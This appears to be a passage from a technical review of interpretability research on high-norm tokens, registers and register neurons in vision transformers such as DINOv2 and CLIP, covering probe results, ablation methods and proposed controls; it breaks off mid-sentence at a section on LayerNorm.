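| Dataset | Random ordinary token (%) | Random high-norm token (%) | CLS token (%) |
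|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The most convincing evidence comes from datasets of closely related classes. An ordinary token may be enough to tell that a photograph shows a car, but the car's model can be read almost only from the high-norm tokens and CLS. On ImageNet, high-norm tokens have an advantage of only 3 points over ordinary ones.

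Later work found a larger ImageNet gap between high-norm tokens and ordinary patches. For DINOv2-L, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports 84.5% accuracy from a high-norm token, 73.3% from a central patch and 85.6% from CLS. The high-norm token is nearly as accurate as CLS and more accurate than a patch that usually shows the object. The two studies used different model sizes and possibly different probe training, so the rise from 69.0% to 84.5% may not be an effect of size.

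Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained networks recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. The class probes support the claim about storage, but a probe can't show that the network later retrieves what it has stored.

### Which results carry over to other networks

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated all three probes on six networks. According to their method description, they trained the position and pixel probes on both ordinary tokens and the longest 2%, then scored each group separately. For the class probe, they used 200,000 ImageNet images that each contained at least one token from the longest 2%. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary tokens and the second is for the longest 2%.

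| Network | Exact position (%) | Pixel error | Class (%) | CLS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 | 81.6 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 | 74.8 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 | 81.1 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 | 75.8 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 | 82.0 (mean of tokens) |
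| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 | 80.9 (mean of tokens) |

The DINOv2-S row is the most useful for judging the others because that model has no distinct group of high-norm tokens. The 2% of its tokens with the highest norms still had 9 points lower position accuracy and 36% higher pixel error, so the cutoff alone can produce differences of that size. Pixel error was 175% higher in DINOv2-giant, 88% higher in DeiT3-M and 72% higher in OpenCLIP-B, clearly larger increases than in DINOv2-S. The class advantage was 1.4 points in DINOv2-S and 10 to 18 points in the three plain transformers that have real outliers.

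The loss of position information is much less general. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe placed high-norm tokens in the right cell slightly more often than ordinary ones, though its average error was 6.4 cells, worse than the 5.35 from always guessing the middle. In DeiT3-M, the two measures conflicted in the opposite direction. Ordinary tokens in these two networks already contain little position information. Ordinary tokens in DINOv2 keep much more, which Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute to a training task in which the network must predict the content of hidden patches.

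PVT's perfect position score may be trivial. Its final grid has 49 cells, so the longest 2% is about one token per image. If that token is always in the same cell, a probe that gives one fixed answer scores 100%. PVT's long tokens also contain less information about the class than ordinary ones, and Swin's contain more information about pixels. Long tokens therefore combine poor local information with good global information only in plain ViTs.

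### What registers hold

As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to the input and retrained. The high norms then appeared on the registers instead of the patch tokens. On the aircraft dataset, the probe scored 73.3% on a high-norm patch token in the model without registers and 71.1% on the register in a model with one. The register seems to take over the information that the high-norm tokens held. Local information in the ordinary patch tokens hardly changed, with position accuracy at 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with four.

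For classification, this content largely duplicates what the CLS and patch tokens already provide. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on CLS and the average patch token of three DINOv2 models, then added all four registers to the input. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points in each model and fell in two of them. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) argues that registers hold useful information beyond CLS. The two results are compatible if the extra information concerns something other than the class.

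Some of the information in background tokens concerns the image's overall appearance. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, predicted simple image properties from the average patch token of DINOv2, with and without four registers. The share of variance that the probe explained rose from 0.735 to 0.820 for average colour, but only from 0.211 to 0.228 for a tiny thumbnail of the image. When they trained a decoder to draw the image from the four registers alone, it recovered some of the colour and texture but lost much of the object. A register can still reveal the object's class, because choosing among 1,000 classes takes about ten bits, far less information than drawing the object in the right place.

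Information can be present in the tokens even when a probe recovers it poorly. In the same study, Drexlin and colleagues gave a separate probe every patch token instead of the average, and it explained only 0.573 of the variance in average colour. No information was lost, since the full set contains the average, but the probe had far more inputs to fit and generalised worse. Adding registers raised this score too, to 0.663, whereas shuffled registers and random numbers gave no gain on average.

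Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reach a different view of the patch tokens in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on registers and high-norm tokens at layer 8 of DINOv2-small, then used a vision-language model to describe the patches that most strongly activated each learned feature. Register features matched high-level concepts, while features from the high-norm tokens, which the researchers call a "texture sink", matched background and texture.

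This comparison has two problems. First, DINOv2-small has no visible outliers, and Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of its tokens with the largest norms, a percentage taken from DINOv2-giant. Their "high-norm" tokens are probably just the upper end of the ordinary range. Second, even in a network with real outliers, labelling a feature from the patches where it is active would tend to give "background texture", because outlier tokens lie on smooth patches. That label describes the pixels under the token, but the class probes show that a high-norm token can contain much information that its own pixels do not.

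Varma and colleagues' ablations are also hard to interpret. Deleting the five most active register features reduced the similarity between original and altered patch representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for high-norm features. But deleting the five *least* active register features reduced it by nearly as much, 47.05%, so the effect can't depend on what the deleted features represent. Varma and colleagues suggest that the registers share a stabilising role, because replacing one register with its mean had a negligible effect, while replacing a second caused a sudden drop of about 0.50. Another possibility is that inserting the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction caused much of the reduction, since the reconstruction's cosine similarity with the original tokens was only about 0.63.

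A network may also not use information that a probe can read from its tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* describes masked autoencoders, which are ViTs trained to fill in hidden patches. Their extra token acts as a register when the classifier uses only patch tokens. Fixing this token at its average over 10,000 images left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at all three model sizes, so accuracy didn't depend on any information the token held about individual images.

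In DINO's latest version, the relevant tokens to probe are the registers. According to *DINOv3* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters still developed high-norm tokens in low-information background when trained without countermeasures. Adding four registers removed them, whereas changing the attention mechanism left some. Drexlin and colleagues found that adding DINOv3's registers to its patch tokens reduced a decoder's pixel error by 2.96%, close to the 3.28% for DINOv2. This suggests that DINOv3's registers also hold information about appearance, but it doesn't show whether they hold information about the class.

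### Features that move when the image shifts

Ro and colleagues looked for global information differently, by cutting two overlapping crops from each image, offset by one patch horizontally and vertically. The shared patches have identical pixels in both crops but different positions and slightly different surroundings. If a token is high-norm because of what its patch shows, the token for that patch should be high-norm in both crops.

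High-norm tokens often appeared in different places in two crops of the same image. Ro and colleagues measured how far, in patches, the attention in one crop would have to move to match the other. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the average was 5.4 patches for attention to high-norm tokens and 2.5 for attention to the rest. In the larger ViT-L/14, the averages were 4.4 and 1.3. Presumably, many patches in a smooth sky are equally suitable, and a small change in context is enough to switch which one gets the high-norm token. This makes it harder to interpret a high norm as an assessment of one particular patch.

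Ro and colleagues then gave each feature of a sparse autoencoder a Contextual Dependency Score (CDS), the average shift of its activation map between the two crops. Most features had low scores, and they call these local. The high-scoring features, which they call global, were active mainly on high-norm tokens. In ViT-B/16, the combined activation of the global features averaged 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on other tokens.

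"Global" goes further than the score itself. A marker with no content at all, placed on one smooth patch in the first crop and a different one in the second, would also get a high CDS. Better evidence comes from subtracting each group of features from the patch tokens, averaging what was left and training a classifier on it:

| Network | Original (%) | High-CDS features removed (%) | Low-CDS features removed (%) |
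|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Removing the "global" features never hurt classification, so the probe doesn't need them. The last column shows that plenty of class information remains without the local features. Some of it may be in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which the subtraction also leaves behind. In the third network, this error is 11.5% of the variance across all tokens.

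Ro and colleagues ran the same analysis on SigLIP 2. In its base version, attention to high-norm tokens moved 7.2 patches between crops, compared with 3.8 for other tokens. Removing the high-CDS features again improved ImageNet classification. These classifiers used the average of all patch tokens, so the improvement doesn't show what a single high-norm token contains.

The apparent movement in SigLIP 2 may be an artifact of the crop test. *Tango* (2026) found that some attention sinks in SigLIP have the same grid position in every image, mostly around the corners, and that their large norms start with the position embeddings. If SigLIP 2 also has fixed sinks, they could appear to move in the crop test because it compares only the patches that the two crops share. This excludes the top row and left column of one crop and the bottom row and right column of the other. A fixed sink in the top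 left corner would then count in one crop, and a fixed sink in the bottom right corner in the other. The measured shift would span almost the entire grid, although neither sink had moved. Plotting how often each grid cell is high-norm would show whether the sinks are fixed.

### Lazy aggregation

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that high-norm tokens are one symptom of a broader behaviour that ViTs learn in training, which they call lazy aggregation. In lazy aggregation, information about the object spreads into the many background tokens, and the network uses these as a shortcut to represent the whole image. They propose two causes. Image-level labels don't indicate which patches matter, and attention allows any patch to receive information from any other.

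The main measure is the patch score, the cosine similarity between a patch token and CLS. The highest-scoring patch in each image fell inside the object's bounding box 42.7% of the time in an ImageNet-trained ViT, compared with 68.4% in a ResNet, where the average of all locations stands in for CLS. Adding registers to the ViT did not help (41.5%). The figure was also low, at 45.3%, for the original DINO, which has no high-norm tokens. Background tokens can therefore resemble CLS without having unusually high norms.

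Shi and colleagues next removed patches from the input image and ran the network again. Removing more than half of them, starting with the highest scores, left accuracy intact or slightly improved it. Removing 70%, starting with the lowest scores, reduced accuracy by up to 60%. The network evidently doesn't need the pixels under the high-scoring tokens. But it recomputes every token after patches are removed and can use other patches for the purpose the high-scoring ones served, so the tokens themselves may still matter.

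Two training experiments tested the proposed causes:

- With larger patches, which reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%, the share of top-scoring patches inside the box rose from 44% to 52%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.
- When attention in every layer of a smaller ViT could reach only nearby tokens, the share rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, and accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

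Both results fit the account, although each change also made the network worse overall. The researchers' own remedy avoids this problem. For each channel, it averages only the patch tokens whose values change least under a smoothing filter, and uses the result as the image summary. For the ImageNet-trained ViT, the share rose to 55.1%, and the high-norm tokens disappeared. ImageNet accuracy did not fall in the two ablation studies, one with captions and one with labels, so at least in these networks, accurate classification doesn't depend on storing information in background tokens.

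The patch score is the weak point, because a token can be similar to CLS without containing information about the class. If CLS and the background tokens share a component that is constant across images, their cosine similarity will be high whatever the image shows. Comparing each patch with the CLS token of an unrelated image would measure this component. Training a class probe on the high-scoring tokens would test directly whether they contain class information.

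The timing also suggests that lazy aggregation and high-norm tokens are separate phenomena. In Shi and colleagues' ViT, the top-scoring patch tended to lie in the background from the earliest stages of training, and this barely changed afterwards. In DINOv2, high-norm tokens appeared only after a third of training. An early spread of object information into the background could still help high-norm tokens form later.

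### How an empty marker could hold the class

Darcet and colleagues regard high-norm tokens as storage for information about the whole image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* instead treats CLIP's high-norm tokens as largely redundant and independent of the input, because they belong to the group of tokens that is most similar across images. Robinson and colleagues' null code has a correlation of 0.996 between images, which seems to support the second interpretation.

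The conflict is partly verbal. A null code is supposed to mark a *patch* as uninformative, while a class probe examines the *token*, which by then has received information from everywhere else. The rest is a question of how much room a nearly constant vector leaves for other content. Write the marked token from image $i$ as

$$x_i = c + r_i ,$$

where $c$ is the shared code and $r_i$ is a remainder that differs between images. If the remainders are unrelated to $c$ and to each other, the correlation between two such tokens is about

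$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.996 means that the remainder $r_i$, the part of token $x_i$ left after subtracting the shared code $c$, accounts for 0.4% of the variance and is about 6% as long as the token. The shared code doesn't interfere with a linear probe reading the remainder, because it adds the same amount $w\cdot c$ for every image and the intercept $b$ absorbs it: $w\cdot x_i + b = w\cdot r_i + (w\cdot c + b)$.

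For very long tokens, even a 6% remainder is large. Wang and colleagues report an angle of 5.5 degrees between images in DINOv2-giant, which implies a remainder of about 7%. The tokens' average norm is 434, so this remainder has a length of about 29, half that of an ordinary token. Class probes on high-norm tokens in the same network reach 68 to 69% on ImageNet. So the class can be read from tokens that point in nearly the same direction, and it must be in their small deviations from that direction or in their lengths. Length is a single number and could hardly separate 1,000 classes that well.

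Wang and colleagues found that high-norm tokens within one image were 3.1 degrees apart on average, while the averages of these tokens for different images were 5.5 degrees apart. If the deviations were random from token to token, averaging would cancel much of them, and the image averages would be less than 3.1 degrees apart. High-norm tokens from the same image therefore share something specific to that image, though it could be brightness as easily as class.

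It remains a hypothesis that the same holds for the null code in ViT-CLIP, where Robinson and colleagues measured the 0.996 but did not probe the tokens. The obvious test is to subtract the code and probe again. Subtracting the constant vector $c$ would prove nothing, however, because the intercept already absorbs it and a retrained probe would score the same. The test has to remove everything along the code's direction, including differences in strength between images:

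1. Estimate the code in one layer from one set of images, scale it to length one and call it $\hat{c}$.
2. On other images, split each marked token into its strength along the code, $a = x\cdot\hat{c}$, and the remainder, $r = x - a\hat{c}$.
3. Train separate class probes, with equal numbers of examples, on $x$, on $r$ and on $a$ alone.
4. Do the same for unmarked tokens from equally smooth background patches.

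If the hypothesis is right, $r$ should score about as well as $x$, and $a$ close to chance. If the marked tokens are empty, $x$ should score no better than the unmarked background tokens. A large drop from $x$ to $r$ would mean the strength of the code varies with the class, which would count against calling it null. Repeating the test after inpainting the object would show how much of the score comes from scenery.

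An observation by Darcet and colleagues suggests how a network could use both parts of such a token. In OpenCLIP, the high-norm tokens stood out in maps of the attention keys and queries but not in maps of the values, as if the value weights cancelled whatever made them unusual. If those weights map $c$ to nearly zero, the shared code would draw attention to the token, but attention would pass on only the remainder. The maps came from a single image, and Darcet and colleagues left the question for later work.

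## Finding and ablating the neurons that mark background tokens

*Ablation* tests whether a network uses the information that probes find in its tokens. Researchers remove or replace an activation during the forward pass and measure how the output changes. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found ten feed-forward neurons that control the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and named them *register neurons*. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy by about a fifth, but moving their activity to an extra token outside the image did not lower it.

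### Choosing what replaces an activation

No activation value represents a unit's absence, so every ablation has to replace the unit's activation with some other value. A unit's activation on image $x$ can be written as $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average over many images and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average on image $x$.

| Ablation | New value | What the network loses |
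|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $\delta(x)$ |
| Resampling | $a(x')$, from another image | $\delta(x)$, in exchange for $\delta(x')$ |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the output least | $\delta(x)$ |
| Moving | The same activity at another token | The link between activity and location |

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but often a poor one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is arbitrary and can push later layers well outside their usual range, while the mean and resampling remove only what varies between inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduces the optimised constant in the fourth row. Resampling needs many replacement images. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that averaging the effects of resampling is not the same as mean ablation, because the network responds nonlinearly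 to the average activation.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* shows how much the choice between zeroing activations and setting them to their averages can matter. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing four massive activations cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm, so the loss was specific to the massive ones. In CLIP's ViT-L, zeroing the two largest activations at layer 13 significantly reduced ImageNet accuracy, while setting them to their averages hardly changed it. Both networks therefore need these activations to be large, but don't need them to vary with the input.

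Replacing a component's output with zero can also make the component look less important than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a small set of components in language models, a supposed circuit for the prediction, and replaced the outputs of all the others. The models still made the same prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. The zeros had also removed the effect of components that supported other answers.

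In an image, a unit has a value at every location, so its mean depends on which locations are averaged. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 50 on 4 of 196 patches and 0 on the rest. Its mean over all patches is about 1, and writing 1 everywhere removes the peaks almost as thoroughly as zero ablation does. Its mean over only the 4 marked patches is 50, and writing that value back at the same patches changes nothing. The harmless mean ablations in LLaMA2 and CLIP used this second kind of mean. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the unit's most common value instead, which is also roughly zero for a neuron that is inactive on most patches.

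Resampling has a similar problem, because the second image will usually have its peaks in other places, so copying its activation map moves the marks as well as changing their strength. The choice of second image also determines what the test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example from language in which swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden reveals the components that distinguish the two, but not those that respond to political leaders in general. For a background unit, a copy of the photograph with the object removed by inpainting would test dependence on the object, while a photograph of another scene would test dependence on nearly everything at once.

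Whatever value replaces a unit's activation, a drop in accuracy has four possible explanations. The unit may carry evidence about the class. It may cause later layers to ignore certain patches, or it may supply a constant that those layers need for every image. Finally, later layers may not process the replacement value correctly. Zeroing a unit produces the same drop in all four cases, so the drop alone does not show which explanation is correct.

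### Searching for the neurons

Jiang and colleagues first located the feed-forward layer after which the norms jump. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, it was in layer 6, and the CLS token's strongest attention to a patch rose right afterwards. In DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers, it was in layer 17.

They then compared that layer's neuron activations at each image's highest-norm patch and at a random ordinary patch. In OpenCLIP, the average activations at ordinary patches formed a roughly symmetric distribution. At the highest-norm patch, most neurons had activations close to zero, and fewer than ten had consistently high activations (fewer than 25 in DINOv2-L). In the example maps, these neurons were active at all the high-norm positions, not only the highest. Some neurons in earlier layers had nearly the same maps, although no token had an unusually high norm yet.

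This suggested an automatic search. Let $O_i$ be the set of tokens in image $I_i$ whose norm exceeds a threshold, and let $a_n(I_i,p)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at token $p$. Each neuron's score over $M$ images is

$$s_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_n(I_i, p),$$

and the search returns the $k$ neurons with the highest scores. For OpenCLIP, the settings were layers up to 5, a norm threshold of 75 and $k = 10$. Counting from layer 0, that is ten neurons out of 18,432. For DINOv2-L, they were layers up to 17, a threshold of 150 and $k = 45$. So the first search stopped short of the layer where the norms jump and the second included it.

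The score has two weaknesses. It leaves out activations on ordinary tokens, so a neuron that is highly active everywhere can outrank one that is active only on the high-norm patches. It also leaves out output weights. A neuron adds $a_n(p)\,w_n$ to token $p$, where $w_n$ is its output vector, so a moderately active neuron with a long output vector can contribute more than a very active one with a short vector. Subtracting the neuron's average activation on ordinary tokens and multiplying by $\lVert w_n \rVert$ would address both problems.

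The layer at which one measures the norms also matters. In DINOv2-L, the highest norms drop in the last layer, so Jiang and colleagues used the second-to-last layer to find the patch with the highest norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that some patches in the same model received very high attention from CLS but had no unusual norm at the output. They classed these as "high-attention tokens", separate from high-norm ones. A simpler explanation may be that these tokens had high norms one layer earlier.

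### Moving the high norms

Finding neurons that are active on high-norm tokens doesn't show that they cause the norms. To test this, Jiang and colleagues chose a target token $t$ and changed each register neuron's activation map to

$$a'_n(p) = \begin{cases} \max_q a_n(q) & \text{if } p = t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rest of the network ran as usual. When the target was a random patch, that patch took on the high norm and received most of the attention that CLS had given to the old high-norm patches, and no other patch stood out. The intervention also worked with several targets at once, and the researchers used it to arrange high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. It also worked in DINOv2-L.

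Two controls in OpenCLIP used random neurons instead of register neurons, with the same number per layer. The first copied each random neuron's own highest activation to the target patch. The second copied the much higher value from a corresponding register neuron. The target's norm stayed low both times. The second result is more informative because it rules out the possibility that strongly activating any ten neurons would raise a token's norm. Unlike random neurons, register neurons have output vectors with large weights at the same few coordinates, such as 408 and 579, so their contributions add up instead of partly cancelling.

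Random neurons differ from register neurons both in the patches they respond to and in the coordinates they write to. A stricter control would use neurons that also respond most strongly to smooth patches but write to other coordinates.

Changing neurons in layer 5 or earlier automatically changed which patches activated the neurons in layer 6. Ablating the ten neurons therefore also changes the activity of many others, so the ten cause the high norms only as the start of a longer chain.

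### Deleting the activity compared with moving it off the image

Jiang and colleagues also moved the activity outside the image patches, to an extra token they added to the input with all its values set to zero. They call this token a *test-time register* because it takes the place of a register token without any retraining. After the move, the extra token had a high norm and none of the patch tokens did.

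They measured the effect with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of captions that each name a class. This method doesn't train a new classifier on the altered network, which could have learned to compensate for the change.

| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.3 |
| Register neurons set to zero | 55.6 |
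| Activity moved to an extra token | 71.3 |

Zeroing the neurons lowered accuracy by 15.7 points, 22% of its original value. Moving their activity (third row) left accuracy the same to the first decimal, even though the moved activity no longer identifies any patch. The drop from zeroing is therefore not evidence that the network uses these neurons to locate the background. Accuracy also stayed the same in the larger ViT-L/14, at 76.4%. The network needs the activity somewhere, though a fixed bias in the attention layers can substitute for it.

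This is the best evidence so far against the idea that the null code tells later layers which patches to ignore. If it did, removing it from all the patches should have reduced accuracy. The inference assumes that the high-norm tokens are the ones Robinson and colleagues describe, which is likely, but neither study checked this. The evidence is also limited to average accuracy on ImageNet, which could hide changes in individual predictions that cancel out. Photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as those in Waterbirds, would be a tougher test.

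Two more controls would strengthen the comparison. Zeroing the neurons while keeping the empty extra token would show whether the token's presence alone helps, since the model then has one more token to attend to. Zeroing the same number of random neurons would show how much any ablation of that size lowers accuracy, because the earlier random-neuron experiments measured only norms and attention.

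The extra token's starting value and the number of extra tokens matter little. In DINOv2-L, starting the token from zeros, random values or the average patch token gave nearly identical class probe results. Splitting the activity over five extra tokens barely changed what they passed to the other tokens (cosine similarity 0.985).

### Segmentation, depth and object discovery

Classification uses a summary of the image, so it could fail to reveal damage to individual patch tokens. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested tasks that need an answer for each location. For segmentation and depth, they trained linear probes on the patch tokens. For object discovery, they used LOST, which needs no labels. It links patches with similar features, then grows a region from the patch with the fewest links.

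| Task | DINOv2-L | With trained registers | With test-time register | OpenCLIP | With test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, ADE20k (mean overlap, %) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Depth, NYUv2 (error, lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 | 0.603 | 0.595 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2007 (%) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 | 30.8 | 30.9 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2012 (%) | 36.8 | 60.2 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
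| Object discovery, COCO (%) | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 23.4 | 23.6 |

Moving the activity never lowered performance in these tests. The gains in segmentation and depth are small, as expected when only about 2% of tokens are affected. Object discovery with LOST improved by 17 to 22 points in DINOv2-L, because LOST compares patches with each other and a few very unusual ones can distort its result for the whole image. It hardly changed in OpenCLIP. Jiang and colleagues point out that OpenCLIP's value vectors already suppress most of the background noise, and LOST could use those vectors because the paper reports the best result among keys, queries and values.

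The network with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so its results are less directly comparable than they appear in the table. The test-time method changes only the location of the activity, so the differences between its column and the first are easier to interpret.

They also turned the last layer's CLS attention into a rough outline of the object. OpenCLIP's overlap with the true outline rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a language model with a CLIP image encoder, the average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2 with a test-time register.

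### Marking a patch that contains misleading text

Register neurons normally mark patches that have little information to lose. To test how marking affects an informative patch, Jiang and colleagues used typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes CLIP name the word instead of the object. Their test set, RTA-100, contains about 1,000 such photographs. They used text-recognition software to find the largest piece of text in each photograph, then moved the register neurons' activity onto the patches it covered.

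The attack succeeded in 50.5% of cases on the unchanged CLIP and in 7.5% after the intervention. Painting over the text with the average colour of the region gave 7.6%. Marking the patches therefore suppressed the word about as well as removing it from the photograph. (The researchers also count 0.02% of neurons changed against roughly 10% of pixels, but this flatters the neurons, which act on every patch that contains text.)

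So the network can mark informative patches too. The mark itself removes the patch's influence, presumably because the patch's content never reaches the other tokens. The local probes may have recovered little about position and pixels from high-norm tokens because marking removed that information, even if the patches originally contained it. When the neurons mark part of an object, the network may also lose some information about the object.

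Placing the same number of marks on patches without text would be a useful control. If that also reduced the attack's success, part of the effect would come from disturbing the network in general.

### When other tokens take over

An ablation can also fail because the network has a backup for what was removed. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to the high-norm tokens in CLIP's ViT-L/14, usually two or three per image, from layer 9 onward. They then checked layer 13 for any patch that received at least as much attention from CLS as CLS gave to itself. They added this patch to the blocked set and reran the layers, repeating the process until no new ones appeared.

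Each time Lu and colleagues blocked the strongest token, another patch took on its high norm and attention. These substitutes appeared in a roughly fixed order. Lu and colleagues call them "artifact tokens", which is confusing because other studies use "artifact" for the original high-norm tokens. The substitutes don't have extreme norms until the original tokens are blocked, so they don't show up in a histogram of norms before then.

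In a second experiment, they replaced these tokens with their nearest ordinary neighbours at different depths and measured how well CLIP matched COCO images with captions:

- Before the high norms had formed, the replacement did no harm, because other patches took over.
- Just after they had formed, replacing only the original tokens reduced performance somewhat. Replacing the substitutes as well reduced it considerably.
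- In the final layers, replacing both groups helped. The correct image came first for 37.5% of captions instead of 35.3%, and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.96% to 76.26%.

An investigator who tried only one depth could conclude that the tokens are useless, essential or harmful.

The first result seems to conflict with the large drop that Jiang and colleagues measured, possibly because the two studies removed different things. Replacing a token leaves the neurons intact, so they can mark another patch, while zeroing the neurons prevents them from marking a substitute. The studies also used different networks, and nobody appears to have run both interventions on either network.

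If ablating a single unit has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the unit is unimportant. Suppose a later layer effectively depends on $\max(a_1, a_2)$, so that one active unit is enough. Removing one unit then has no effect, and the signal is lost only when both are removed. The same could apply to the ten register neurons, since they write to the same coordinates. Jiang and colleagues zeroed them together, so their results don't show how much each one contributes. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of self-repair in language models.

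One way to look for backup units is to ablate units in growing groups and watch for a sudden drop. Another is to ablate one unit while holding its possible substitutes at their values from the unaltered run. If the drop appears only when the substitutes are held fixed, the unit had a backup.

Varma and colleagues may have seen the same pattern in DINOv2-small, where the patch tokens changed abruptly only when they replaced a second register with its mean. Signals like those of high-norm tokens also reappeared in the attention maps at that point. Yet *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* fixed all four registers at their means in every layer of the small DINOv2 model, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%.

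These results are hard to reconcile. One study measured the patch tokens and the other measured classification accuracy, which may stay the same even when the patch tokens change. The studies may also have computed their means differently. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, a single register holds the massive activations, so averaging across registers would dilute them, while averaging each register separately would preserve them. Repeating Varma and colleagues' ablation with a separate mean for each register and layer, and measuring accuracy as well, should resolve the disagreement.

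### What triggers the neurons

The usual explanation for the high norms is that the network recognises patches with little information. Most of the evidence is Darcet and colleagues' finding that these patches resemble their neighbours. But a patch of clear sky resembles its neighbours, has little internal contrast and reveals little about the object, and any one of these properties could be the trigger. Baxevanakis and colleagues, who repeated the measurement, still consider the source of the high norms an open question.

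A feed-forward neuron receives one token at a time, so it can respond to how a patch compares with its neighbours only if attention in an earlier layer has already written that comparison into the token. Low contrast within the patch is a simpler candidate because that information is in the token from the start. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ro and colleagues found that the same patch, with identical pixels, can be marked in one crop of an image and unmarked in another.

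Lu and colleagues' interventions on CLIP's ViT-L/14 suggest that the context comes in through attention. When they skipped attention in layers 9 to 12, some tokens still grew very long, but tokens that normally stay ordinary in length replaced some of the usual ones. The candidates are already settled by layer 8. Attention in layers 9 and 10 determines which of them grow, and the feed-forward sublayers in layers 11 and 12 produce most of the growth.

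Attention appears to determine which candidates are marked by letting them suppress one another. When Lu and colleagues deleted what one candidate passed to the other tokens, without changing the attention weights, the other candidates grew. The researchers then deleted only what the strongest candidate passed to others, leaving what it passed to itself. The other candidates grew again and suppressed it, so by the end of layer 10 it was smaller than in the unaltered network. A patch can therefore go unmarked because another candidate was slightly stronger, even if both are equally blank.

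Jiang and colleagues describe register neurons as having an "image-independent role" that one can't discover by correlating their activations with image features. This fits the neurons' effect, since activating them creates a mark equally well on a random patch, on text or outside the image. It fits less well with when they normally activate, because they tend to activate in uniform regions. Being able to place a mark anywhere shows that the neurons are sufficient to create it, but doesn't show what normally activates them.

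Artificial images could separate the candidate triggers. A flat grey patch surrounded by gravel has low contrast but differs from its neighbours. If identical gravel tiles are aligned with the patch grid, every patch is textured but matches its neighbours. If the neurons respond more strongly to the grey patch, low contrast matters more than similarity to neighbours. Comparing the bare runway under an aeroplane with an equally bare road under a dog could test whether class information matters.

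Because the patches compete, the test should record how strongly each one qualifies as well as which ones end up marked. The activations of the early register neurons would show this before the competition starts. Lu and colleagues' blocking procedure gives a second measure, since the order in which substitutes appear ranks the patches by suitability. One could then check on ordinary photographs whether contrast, similarity to neighbours or how much hiding a region changes the class scores best predicts that ranking.

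## What the marked tokens do in the computation

Zeroing the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy, but moving their activity to a token outside the image did not. Later layers therefore depend on something in the marked tokens, but which patches are marked hardly affects ImageNet accuracy. Researchers have proposed that a marked token may suppress the features of its own patch, serve as a harmless target for attention, supply a constant that the network adds to other tokens, or send those tokens information about the whole image.

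The last three depend on what attention takes from the marked token, which can differ between *heads*. An attention layer combines the outputs of several heads (16 in ViT-L), each with its own query, key and value weights, so the same token can have a value vector close to zero in one head and a long one in another.

### Masking through LayerNorm

For a token $x$ with $D$ entries, LayerNorm computes

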